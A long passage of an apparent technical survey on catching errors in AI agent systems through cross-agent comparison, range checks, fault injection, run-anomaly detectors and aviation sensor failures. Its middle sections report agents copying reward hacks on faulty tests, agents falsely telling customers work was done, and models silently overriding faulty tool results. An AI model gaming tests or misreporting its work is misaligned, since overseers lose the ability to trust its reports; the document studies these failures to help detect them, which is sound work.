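*ExComm* (2026) compares agents' beliefs rather than their next actions. Four agents work on the same problem, and each keeps a list of facts it has established. After every step, a separate module checks the four lists for contradictions. For example, if one agent has found that the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8 is 72 and another has found that it is 96, the module tests both numbers in Python. It sends the result only to the agents involved in the conflict.

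To estimate how many errors this could reveal, the researchers ran four agents without letting them communicate and classified each error by what the other three had recorded up to the same step. The problems came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code.

| What the other three agents had recorded | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| At least one had a different claim | 71.5% | 67.0% |
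| All had the same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| None mentioned the fact | 22.9% | 19.4% |

Most errors were therefore detectable, and all four agents rarely made the same one. The problem of unmentioned errors doesn't arise when comparing single answers, but agents that work freely on a task may never establish the same fact, which leaves nothing to compare. An operator can avoid this by requiring every agent to record certain values, such as the invoice total and the bank account.

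These percentages would be lower for a check with only two agents, because three other agents had a chance to contradict each error. If only one of the three disagreed each time, a randomly chosen second agent would have exposed only about 22–24% of the errors. The figures also don't measure the false alarm rate, which is how often agents contradict each other when the first one is right.

Language models found and classified the errors using reference solutions. One of the three labelling models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also used for all four agents. Because the agents all used the same model, the results show how often copies of one model make different mistakes, but not how much a different model would add.

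Average accuracy rose from 39.8% for four separate Gemini agents to 46.2% when the agents communicated. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, it rose from 56.7% to 62.3%. Accuracy with communication was higher than with the best competing method by 5.7 percentage points for Gemini and 5.0 for Qwen. Communication also raised the share of errors that the Gemini agents corrected before giving a final answer from 18.5% to 38.7%.

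Comparing facts explains only part of this. A second module checks the agents' plans and prompts an agent to try another approach if two plans are too similar. On AIME 2024, comparing facts raised the share of errors corrected from 32.6% to only 33.6%, and adding the second module raised it to 50.6%. On the hardest GAIA questions, the share rose from 9.7% to 13.3% with the comparison alone and to 25.6% with both. Comparing facts accounted for about 6 of the 7 points of accuracy gained on AIME 2024, but very little of the gain on the hardest GAIA questions.

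The module that settles conflicts can also be wrong. On one GAIA question, it confused two units and wrongly corrected a valid calculation. The agents still answered correctly because they had kept their own result next to the correction. In tests on two sets of problems, adding corrections to the lists gave better accuracy than overwriting the agents' claims.

### Different models on the same task

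Few experiments have different models carry out the same tool call or computer action separately and then compare the results. In most recent systems, the other models review a proposal or take over from the first one. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that passes a click to a larger model when a small model's confidence is low. The paper projects savings of up to 78% with accuracy within 2 percentage points of using the large model throughout. The larger model can't catch mistakes that the small model makes with high confidence, because it never receives those steps.

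In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a panel of varied models judges proposed changes to cloud systems before they take effect. The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single judge. The test left out ambiguous cases, which are probably the hardest for any panel. An operator would also need to know how often the panel blocked safe changes.

Combining answers from different models helped much less in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model each decided how the same bets on real-world events had turned out, with about 82% accuracy. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and combining their answers raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 9 if their errors had been independent.

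*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on software for analysing records of agent runs, contains the most detailed comparison of different models working as agents. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 investigated the same 2,737 warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws. They had the same tools and up to 20 steps per warning to decide whether it was real. According to the answer key, 89% of the warnings were false alarms.

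All four agents were wrong on 574 warnings, or 21%. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about 120. Nearly half of the 574 came from one software project, and Dar suspects that many of its labels are wrong, because the code the agents objected to does look open to attack. Without that project, all four were wrong on 309 warnings, still nearly five times the expected number. A comparison check would have raised no alarm on any of these, because the verdict was either yes or no, so agents that were all wrong had all given the same answer.

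All four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on one group of warnings about web page code, but they were nearly always right about code they recognised as third-party or not in live use. An operator who knew this could send every warning in the first group to a person, even when the agents agreed.

Dar also compared the agents' actions, scoring similarity from 0 for runs with no actions in common to 1 for runs with the same mix of actions. Two different models investigating the same warning scored 0.58 on average, while one model investigating two different warnings scored 0.29. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts scored only 0.022 lower than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order and looked up the same pattern, but one called the finding a vulnerability and the other called it a false alarm.

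A check that compared only these agents' tool calls would therefore have missed most of their disagreements. Comparing conclusions partway through a run wouldn't have helped much either, because at the 60% mark Claude had stated a leaning in only about half of the sampled runs and Gemini 3 Pro in about one in six. Asking each agent for a provisional verdict could allow an earlier comparison, but stating one might influence the rest of the investigation.

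This differs from Mehta's result for Gemini 3 Pro, where varied actions were a sign of error. Both results can be true, because Mehta compared repeated runs of one model, Dar compared different models, and the two studies used different tasks. An operator should test whether actions or conclusions are more informative before choosing which to compare.

### When agents see each other's work

All these comparisons lose value if the agents communicate before answering. Suppose two invoice agents share a notes file, and one wrongly writes that the supplier uses a full stop as the decimal mark. The other reads the note and treats the comma in "840,00" as a thousands separator. Both report €84,000, but their agreement adds no evidence because the same mistake produced both amounts.

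*ExComm* tests this directly by adapting two older methods to the same agents. In debate, agents read each other's progress and revise their own. In "mixture of agents", all agents continue from one merged summary. The paper measures how much the agents' wording differed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Difference in wording | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 53.0 | 64.4% | 41.0% |
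| Mixture of agents | 4.2 | 63.9% | 42.6% |
| *ExComm* | 60.5 | 72.5% | 46.2% |

Four agents that never communicated scored 65.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.8% on average. Debate and mixture of agents gave no benefit on the AIME problems but helped on most GAIA questions, where one agent may find a document that the others missed. Sharing information can improve the final answer, but it also makes agreement between the agents less informative. Mixture of agents then merges their work, which leaves very little for a check to compare.

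*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) found little benefit from debate when all the agents ran the same model. With five copies of a Qwen model, debate scored within about 2 percentage points of a majority vote on three tests, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Debate should help more when an argument is easy to check, as when an agent points to the line on the invoice that gives the shipping charge.

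Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The agent could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

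When they worked alone, 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

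In one experiment, a reviewing model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that cheats spread because agents treat an "accepted" label as permission and because the code itself shows how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. The second reason would explain why rejected cheats spread as well.

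In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of those with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test that made honest success impossible. The rates would therefore probably be lower in ordinary work. But if two agents read the same record and both cheat, their programs will pass the same test and their results will match when compared. If a range check rejects a result but the result stays where other agents can read it, they may copy the method.

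This is another reason to hide each agent's work until the comparison is finished and to remove rejected work from any shared record. Clearing the record may not be enough for an agent that has already seen a cheat. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a fresh conversation removed most of the difference.

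## Experiments with faulty tool results and abnormal runs

Most of the errors described so far were made by the models, but a tool can also give an agent a wrong result, such as last week's exchange rate or another customer's invoice. Several research groups have planted such faults by changing what a tool returns before the agent reads it. Because they know where every fault is, they can count how many the agent notices. Other groups collect whole runs and test whether a program can identify the failed ones because they look unusual, which works like a range check on the run instead of on a single value.

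### Faults with and without an error message

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models from three families 24 tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares, and planted at most one fault in each run. Some faults came with an error message because the tool timed out, had disappeared or rejected a parameter name. Others were quiet, meaning the call seemed to succeed but a number had changed by 20% to 60%, a list was missing an item or a field held different content.

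The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message, 58.8% of the runs with a quiet fault, and 26.8% of the runs where the tool had worked. An operator who relied on the agent's reaction to detect quiet faults would therefore miss about 41% of them and get a false alarm in about 27% of the runs without a fault. A language model classified whether the agent had noticed a problem based on its next message, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as a miss.

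Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often, but this made no clear difference to how many runs recovered. When Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every tool result, their detection rate for quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested GPT-based agents that analyse data. The agents solved 92% to 99% of their tasks when the tools worked, but their success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the tool results were silently corrupted.

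Kraishan's runs also suggest a problem with comparing whole runs. Without a planted fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. A check that compared the final state of the accounts would raise an alarm on more than a third of such pairs, though some of those alarms might reflect real mistakes. With a quiet fault, 60% of runs matched a fault-free one, almost the same share. Comparing records would also miss errors caused by a wrong value that an agent only reads, which can change what it tells the user without changing any record.

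### Results that a model can recompute

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested whether models use a wrong tool result when they could work out the right one themselves. Agents solved school mathematics problems with a calculator in one task, and in the other they answered chemistry questions by looking up the energies of molecules and calculating with them. Each tool call had a 15% chance of returning a wrong result. The table shows how often five models used the wrong result, counting only cases where the record of the run made clear whether they did.

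| Model | Wrong lookup, chemistry | Wrong calculation, chemistry | Wrong calculation, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 72% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97% | 75% | 63% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 92% | 23% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 22% | 4% |
| All five | 97% (681 of 702) | 63% (164 of 260) | 11% (184 of 1,702) |

Both tasks used the same calculator, but a model can probably redo a sum with small whole numbers without it, and probably can't redo one with an energy such as −46.2465. The planted errors also differed in size between the tasks, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its strength. The models could not check a lookup by recomputing it. They repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups, and when the first lookup in a run was wrong, 2% to 4% of the final answers were right.

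In the school mathematics task, models often replaced a wrong tool result without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Claude Opus 4.8, which took part only in that task, did this in 260 of 460 cases. This keeps the final answer correct, but nobody learns that the tool is faulty, and the next agent to use it may not be able to correct its errors.

### Which planted faults a range check would catch

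A range check catches a planted fault only if the fault is large compared with the value's normal variation. The next table shows the faults from both experiments applied to the €840 invoice. The limits come from earlier examples: €300 to €2,000 for the amount, a daily change of at most 3% in the exchange rate, and invoice lines that must sum to the total.

| Planted fault | Effect on the invoice agent | Result |
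|---|---|---|
| Amount moved by 20–60% | €840 becomes €336–€672 or €1,008–€1,344 | Passes |
| Exchange rate moved by 20–60% | $1.10 becomes $0.88 or less, or $1.32 or more | Alarm |
| Item missing from a list | The shipping line disappears, but the total stays at €840 | Alarm |
| Result off by 1 or 2 | €840 becomes €838–€842 | Passes |
| Neighbouring digits swapped | €840 becomes €804 or €480 | Passes |
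| Lookup off by 0.5–3% | $1.10 becomes $1.067–$1.133 | Passes |
| Value belongs to a similar item | The agent gets another invoice's amount | Passes |

This supplier's ordinary invoices vary by more than 60%, so a range that accepts them can miss an error of that size. The exchange rate changes little from day to day, so its limit can be much narrower, but even that limit misses the small lookup errors that Adeniji and colleagues planted. A value that belongs to a similar item is even harder to catch, because nothing is wrong with the number itself.

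Ordinary code can repeat a calculation and require an exact match, which catches a fault of any size. Planted faults can't show how large real ones usually are, but these may be harder to catch with a range check than the faults a real tool produces, because none of the planted numbers was off by anything like the factor of 100 that a dropped comma causes.

### Why two models agree on a wrong tool result

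If a system gives two models the same wrong lookup result, both will usually use it. Mistral and Llama were the two models least likely to use a wrong result in the chemistry task, but if their choices were independent, both would still use it about 90% of the time. Both would then calculate correctly from the same wrong number and get the same wrong answer, so a comparison check would pass it. This can happen even if the models share no weakness, so choosing a second model from another family wouldn't help much.

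The calculator results are more encouraging, because comparing two models would have exposed most of the calculator's faults in the chemistry task. gpt-oss-120b used every wrong calculation, while Mistral replaced the wrong value with the right one 77% of the time. A comparison can catch a tool's error if at least one model can reach the answer another way.

Freezing tool outputs, as recommended earlier, therefore prevents the comparison from detecting their faults. An operator can avoid this by having ordinary code repeat important lookups before freezing them. In the chemistry experiment, a repeated call would have returned the right value 85% of the time, because the faults were random. If a database holds an old exchange rate, repeating the lookup returns the same wrong rate, so the code has to check a second source.

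### Checking a tool call before it runs

A system can also check what the agent sends to a tool. For a payment, it would check the amount, account and order number before the payment system acts on the request.

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested checks of this kind on 580 simulated tasks in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform. One check tested whether a tool call's arguments were valid, including whether every required field was present and made sense in context. Another looked for necessary calls that the agent had skipped, and a third for redundant or irrelevant calls. If a check found a problem, the agent received an explanation and could retry twice. If the problem remained, the system blocked the call and alerted a person.

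Without the checks, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 tasks. With them, it solved 30 of those and failed only 2 of the 429 it had solved without them. The false alarm rate for individual calls could be higher than this 0.5% loss, because an agent can receive a mistaken warning and still finish the task. A safety instruction in the prompt raised the same agent's overall score by only 0.4 points.

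Naik and colleagues didn't test argument validation separately. Wrong or missing arguments made up about 15% of this agent's failures, or roughly 23 of the 151, while skipped calls made up 46%, so the argument check probably can't account for all 30 recoveries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the tasks, performed the checks and graded the results. If it misinterpreted a task, the same error could affect both the check and the grade.

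Ordinary code can handle some of these checks more predictably. In addition to applying the rules on bank accounts and purchase orders described earlier, it can check that an order number appeared in an earlier tool result, which would catch invented numbers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes an agent that tried to exchange items from order #W0000000, which it had never looked up.

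### Detectors of unusual runs

Checks on single calls can miss a run in which every call looks reasonable but the agent loops, takes the wrong path or stops early. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tried to detect such runs from 16 features, including the number of steps and tool calls, duration, token use and prompt length. They recorded more than 4,000 runs of a stock market assistant and 894 runs of a research and writing assistant. The failures arose naturally, though some prompts were deliberately vague. A script labelled a run faulty if the run contained an error, left the path an expert expected or called any agent or tool more than once.

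One detector, SVDD, learned only from normal runs. It draws a boundary around them and flags any run that falls outside. The researchers tuned its settings on a separate set of labelled runs and did not aim for a particular false alarm rate. SVDD caught 96% of the faulty stock market runs and 98% of the faulty writing runs. The published results imply false alarm rates of about 3% and 24%, respectively. Another detector, XGBoost, learned from both normal and faulty runs. It caught 97% of the faulty stock market runs and 99% of the faulty writing runs, with false alarm rates of about 0.4% and 12%.

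These results make the detectors look better than they are, because the labels and the features overlap. If a run is labelled faulty whenever it calls a tool twice, a detector can predict much of the label from the number of tool calls. The labels also don't reflect whether the final answer was right, so an invoice agent that followed the usual path and extracted €780 would count as normal. SVDD missed every faulty run that XGBoost missed, so using both wouldn't have caught any more than XGBoost alone. Pathak and colleagues found that the runs both methods missed were mostly short ones that had taken a wrong path while every feature stayed in its normal range.

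*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) detects faulty plans from the wording and order of their steps. A small neural network learns from 5,752 good plans which plans suit which tasks and how steps usually follow one another. A plan gets a high score if it suits its task poorly or if the network can't reconstruct its sequence of steps. Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a set in which half the plans were faulty. GPT-5 made the faulty plans by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good ones, such as a search for new apps in a plan for a request about roaming charges and a phone upgrade.

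The detector caught 91% of these, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Inserting steps makes a plan longer, which may explain part of this success. The detector also caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but those contained no good runs, so its false alarm rate there could not be measured.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to read a run, judge whether it is faulty and name the first faulty step. The model gives a verdict, so there is no threshold to set. The researchers created faults by altering one step of a good run and having a model continue from there. Some of these runs failed at the task, while others took unnecessary steps or continued after the task was finished. In a test with equal numbers of good and faulty runs, the detection rate was 82.5%, and 82.9% of the alarms were real. If both figures refer to the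 faulty runs, the false alarm rate was about 17%. The model identified the faulty step 54% of the time, compared with 6% before fine-tuning.

### Failures that consist of doing too little

Naagarajan and Streif studied agent failures that occurred without any planted fault. In their main test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Judged by the final state of the database, it succeeded in 64 of 660 runs. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped early or transferred the customer to a human while the task was still possible. Only 11% of the failures contained a step that made the goal impossible to achieve.

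The main detector uses the model's internal activity just before each step, which is a list of $d$ numbers called $h_t$. From successful runs, the researchers calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number. The score of a step is its distance from normal,

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert,$$

and the score of a run is the highest score among its steps. The threshold is the score that a chosen share of successful runs exceed, here 10%, so setting it takes no failed runs.

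| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activity | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the text | 0.64 |
| Distance of the wording from successful runs | 0.55 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.43 |

Counting the steps did nearly as well as measuring the internal activity. MAKER's long answers were more often wrong, and failed airline runs were longer than successful ones. But failed shop runs were slightly shorter, so a single upper limit on length wouldn't work for both airline and shop runs.

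Omissions are hard to detect because the agent behaves normally until it stops. Some successful runs also end with the same polite handover, since some requests require no change to the database. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures without a tool error, the AUROC for internal activity fell to 0.62. That is probably the most relevant figure for an operator whose alarms already catch tool errors.

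The wording was an unreliable signal. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different model played the customer, while the AUROC of internal activity stayed at about 0.8. But operators can't measure internal activity in most commercial models, because they don't have access to the models' internals.

In a smaller set of 165 runs, a detector that combined internal activity, wording and tool errors caught 63% of failures at a false alarm rate of 10%. The detector's alarm threshold was based on only 21 successful runs, so the false alarm rate in use could be quite different.

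### Agents that wrongly claim success

A failed run is especially hard to notice when the agent reports that it finished the job. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such claims in 9,876 public runs of eight models on τ²-bench, another set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), they told the customer that the work was done.

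False claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could also check and change the settings, which may have discouraged false claims or at least given the agents better information. The cause is uncertain because only one domain worked this way, and it had only 15 false claims. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

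In a second collection, AppWorld, coding agents operated apps for email, shopping and payments, then recorded whether they had succeeded or failed. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agents had marked 75.8% as successes. All 1,879 runs came from older models, including GPT-4o, and from the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure.

Other models did poorly when asked to judge an agent's runs. Advani tried five models with five prompts on τ²-bench, and the best combination had an AUROC of 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to rate a run as complete if it ended in confident language, whatever had happened in the database. On AppWorld, where the judges read only the agents' actions, the best AUROC was 0.54.

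Simple text classifiers did much better. They count words and word pairs, and learn from labelled runs which ones are typical of false claims. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks that were not in the training data. Advani had labelled the false claims by searching the closing messages for certain phrases, so a classifier might just have learned those phrases. But in an easier test, a classifier trained on whole runs reached 0.932, and leaving out the closing message lowered this only to 0.924, so the rest of the run must also contain useful signs.

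A similar classifier that used the sequence of actions scored 0.95 on AppWorld. The score is weaker evidence of how well the classifier would work in practice, where it would have to separate false claims of success from true ones. Every run in the test had failed, so it only had to separate false claims from admitted failures, a difference an operator can read from the status field.

The τ²-bench classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of the task. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to 0.79–0.83, so an operator would need examples from their own system.

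For the invoice agent, a direct check is better than any of these. If the agent reports that it has paid €840, ordinary code can check the bank's records for the payment. A classifier is more useful when no record shows whether the work was done, such as when the agent claims to have answered a customer's question.

### Why balanced tests overstate usefulness

Many of these tests contain far more faulty runs than an operator would see. As the example with 1,000 invoice steps showed, the share of alarms that are real falls as faults become rarer, even if the detection and false alarm rates stay the same. The last column below gives that share recalculated for a system in which 2% of runs are faulty.

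| Detector | Faulty runs in the test | Real alarms in the test | Real alarms if 2% of runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, SVDD, stock market | 62% | 98% | 37% |
| Pathak and colleagues, SVDD, writing | 64% | 88% | 8% |
| Advani, Trajectory Guard | 46% | 94% | 27% |
| Liu and colleagues, TrajAD | 50% | 83% | 9% |
| Naagarajan and Streif, combined signals | 87% | 98% | 11% |
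| Advani, text classifier for false claims | 7% | 50% | 21% |

The classifier for false claims looks worst in its own test because that test had a realistic share of faults. At a fault rate of 2%, it does better than three detectors with published figures between 83% and 98%. These calculations assume that real faults are as easy to detect as those in the tests, which seems doubtful for inserted steps and for labels that overlap with the features.

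The threshold with the best F1 on a balanced set may also flag far too many runs when faults are rare, because an extra false alarm has little effect on F1 when half the runs are faulty. An operator can correct this by choosing the threshold on successful runs, as Naagarajan and Streif do, and limiting alarms to the number people have time to review.

Differences in the share of false claims among test runs can also distort comparisons between methods. Advani reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the text classifier finds 72% of false claims and the best judge only 13%. The published precision figures imply that false claims were about 7% of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. With nearly half the runs being false claims, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find little more than a fifth of the false claims. The gap in AUROC is a fairer comparison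 because it doesn't depend on that share.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still help decide which runs a person should read first. If 2% of runs fail, a run flagged by Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector is nearly six times as likely to be a failure as a run picked at random. Delaying every flagged payment would be harder to justify, since about eight of every nine would be correct.

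## Records from systems in use

Operators of AI agents have published very few records of how their checks perform in daily work. One detailed account from 2026 covers a single agent system. Aircraft, trading systems and satellites have used comparison and range checks for much longer, and their failures are better documented.

### One agent system over eight weeks

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. It links language models to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord. It has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly summary of the user's notes. Its safeguards include 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which test daily whether the system still follows its own rules.

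Between April and early June, Wu investigated 22 silent failures, in which something had gone wrong while every automated indicator looked normal. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. People found about 70% of them by reading the output, for example by noticing that a summary looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because the collection excluded failures that a test caught straight away, so these figures can't be used as a detection rate for the tests.

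Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks of the time could have prevented them. The checks could not have fully prevented any of them, and would have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem. Wu then judged that the checks added afterwards would at least half block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). This figure is not a count of repeat failures that the new checks stopped. For the invoice agent, a limit added after an €84,000 payment would catch the next dropped comma but not a payment to the wrong account.

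In one case, a malformed character caused a request to a model to fail. Because of a logging mistake, the system stored the error text where the next model expected findings from the user's notes. That model turned the text into an analysis of a supposed crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine report. The report would probably have passed a check on its length or format. A check on the stored findings could have caught "HTTP Error 400" before the model turned it into fluent text.

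In another case, 12 tests passed while the live system sent three messages instead of four. The test inputs used a heading format that the live system never produced, so the tests and the code were based on the same wrong assumption. A check by a second model can fail in much the same way if both models misread a decimal comma.

For months, 67 governance checks in Wu's system ran an empty piece of code and counted as passed, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which did not trigger. An operator can test an invoice agent's limits in the same way, by submitting a dummy invoice for €84,000 and confirming that the alarm reaches someone. Confirming delivery matters because, during a nine-hour outage of Wu's system, a quiet-hours filter suppressed the alerts, including those on the emergency channel.

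Wu later added a language model that reviews the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a made-up claim and two faults in its own program, but it also reported that a text had been cut short when it hadn't.

All of this comes from one system described by its builder. Claude helped to build the system, investigate the failures and write the paper, and no outsider checked how Wu classified the incidents. The 70% figure is approximate and may reflect an unusually attentive user. The record also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet. Most of the checks examined code and settings rather than a model's answers. The system used its eight model providers as fallbacks, so the record gives no evidence about comparison checks.

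### A comparison check on labels

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) recommends consensus between several models for live systems. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives counts from an actual comparison, though the models were labelling data for research rather than doing an agent's task. Two models separately sorted developers' problem reports into seven categories, and a third model settled their disagreements. The table shows four of the categories. Its last column assumes that the final set kept every label the first two models agreed on.

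| Category | Labels from model A | Labels from model B | Disputed | Disputed labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain failures | 19 | 113 | 98 | 5 |
| Documentation | 54 | 71 | 47 | 33 |
| Security controls | 107 | 103 | 50 | 38 |
| Monitoring | 60 | 42 | 44 | 39 |

The blockchain category produced about a third of all disputes across the seven categories. Model B had put ordinary program crashes and failed model calls in this category, although the definition required a direct link to the blockchain. When disagreements cluster on one kind of step, one model may be misapplying the instruction, and an operator can fix that once instead of reviewing 98 cases.

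An operator who always trusted the more cautious model would have done well on blockchain failures and badly on monitoring, where the third model kept nearly all the disputed labels. But the third model's decisions are not known to be correct, and they don't show how many of the labels the first two models agreed on were wrong.

### Two frozen sensors that agreed

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner at the end of a lease, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation authority.

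The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The flight computers normally prevent this by limiting the angle.

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. David and Sartorius (2011), two BEA investigators, explain in *Hands across the sea* that water froze inside two of the sensors during the flight and blocked them. The sensors stopped at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the official findings reproduced in Albright's case study of the accident. The monitoring system gave no warning, because the sensors had stopped at almost the same time and angle.

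The crew then slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to test the stall protection, which couldn't activate because the frozen sensors still indicated a safe angle. The stall warning sounded at about the right moment, which shows that the third sensor was working, but the crew lost control while trying to recover. The failed check was only one cause of the accident. The crew also had no special training for such a flight and improvised the test well below the altitude of about 14,000 feet that the Airbus manual called for.

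Another comparison did reveal the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed, so the crew were shown a message to check the weight, but nobody noticed it. The comparison worked because the second estimate didn't depend on the sensors. For the same reason, checking an invoice against the purchase order can reveal errors that a second model reading the same invoice might miss.

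In a similar incident in 2014, the flight computers rejected the sensor that was still working. The *Interim Report* (2015) from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes an Airbus A321 climbing after take-off from Bilbao, Spain, with 109 people on board. Two sensors froze at nearly the same angle. Stall protection activates at a lower angle as an aircraft flies faster, and the frozen reading eventually exceeded that angle. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute.

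About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the third sensor because it differed too much from the average of all three. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the control stick fully back, and had to keep pulling for most of the next hour. Technicians on the ground then looked at the three values and suggested that the first two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off one of the units supplying the frozen values. This turned off the stall protection, and they landed safely.

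In both cases, the check relied on the sensors not failing in the same way at the same time. An invoice agent has this weakness when two models receive the same bad scan or wrong tool result. A simple extra check is to raise an alarm when a value that should vary stays constant, as it does when a sensor stops moving. For example, if the exchange rate hasn't changed for three working days, the source has probably stopped updating.

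### A filter that trusted the next reading

Seven weeks before the Perpignan accident, Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down on its way from Singapore to Perth, throwing people against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the accident to a gap in how the Airbus A330's computers filtered angle-of-attack data.

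Three units supplied the angle, and one of them had started sending brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. The computers normally used the average from units 1 and 2. If either value differed too much from the median of the three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next reading without comparing it with the others. If a unit remained wrong for more than one second, the computers rejected it for the rest of the flight.

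This worked for a single spike and for a lasting error. But unit 1 sent a short spike and then a second one that was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers averaged the false value of 50.6 degrees with a correct one of about 2.3, got about 26 degrees and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

Averaging also made the spike look less extreme. One of the two functions that pushed the nose down switched off if the value from the computers was outside the range of −10 to 30 degrees. The false reading was far outside that range, but the average was inside it. So if an operator combines numbers from several models, each number should be checked against the expected range before they are averaged.

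For most other measurements, the A330 used the middle one of three values, which would have excluded the spikes. Airbus didn't do this for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same direction, making the middle value wrong too. Avoiding the middle value guarded against this shared error but left the system more exposed to a single faulty unit. The designers had also considered two units failing together with similar wrong values, and judged this "extremely improbable". After the 2014 incident, Airbus issued warnings about blocked sensors for the A330 as well as for the A320 family.

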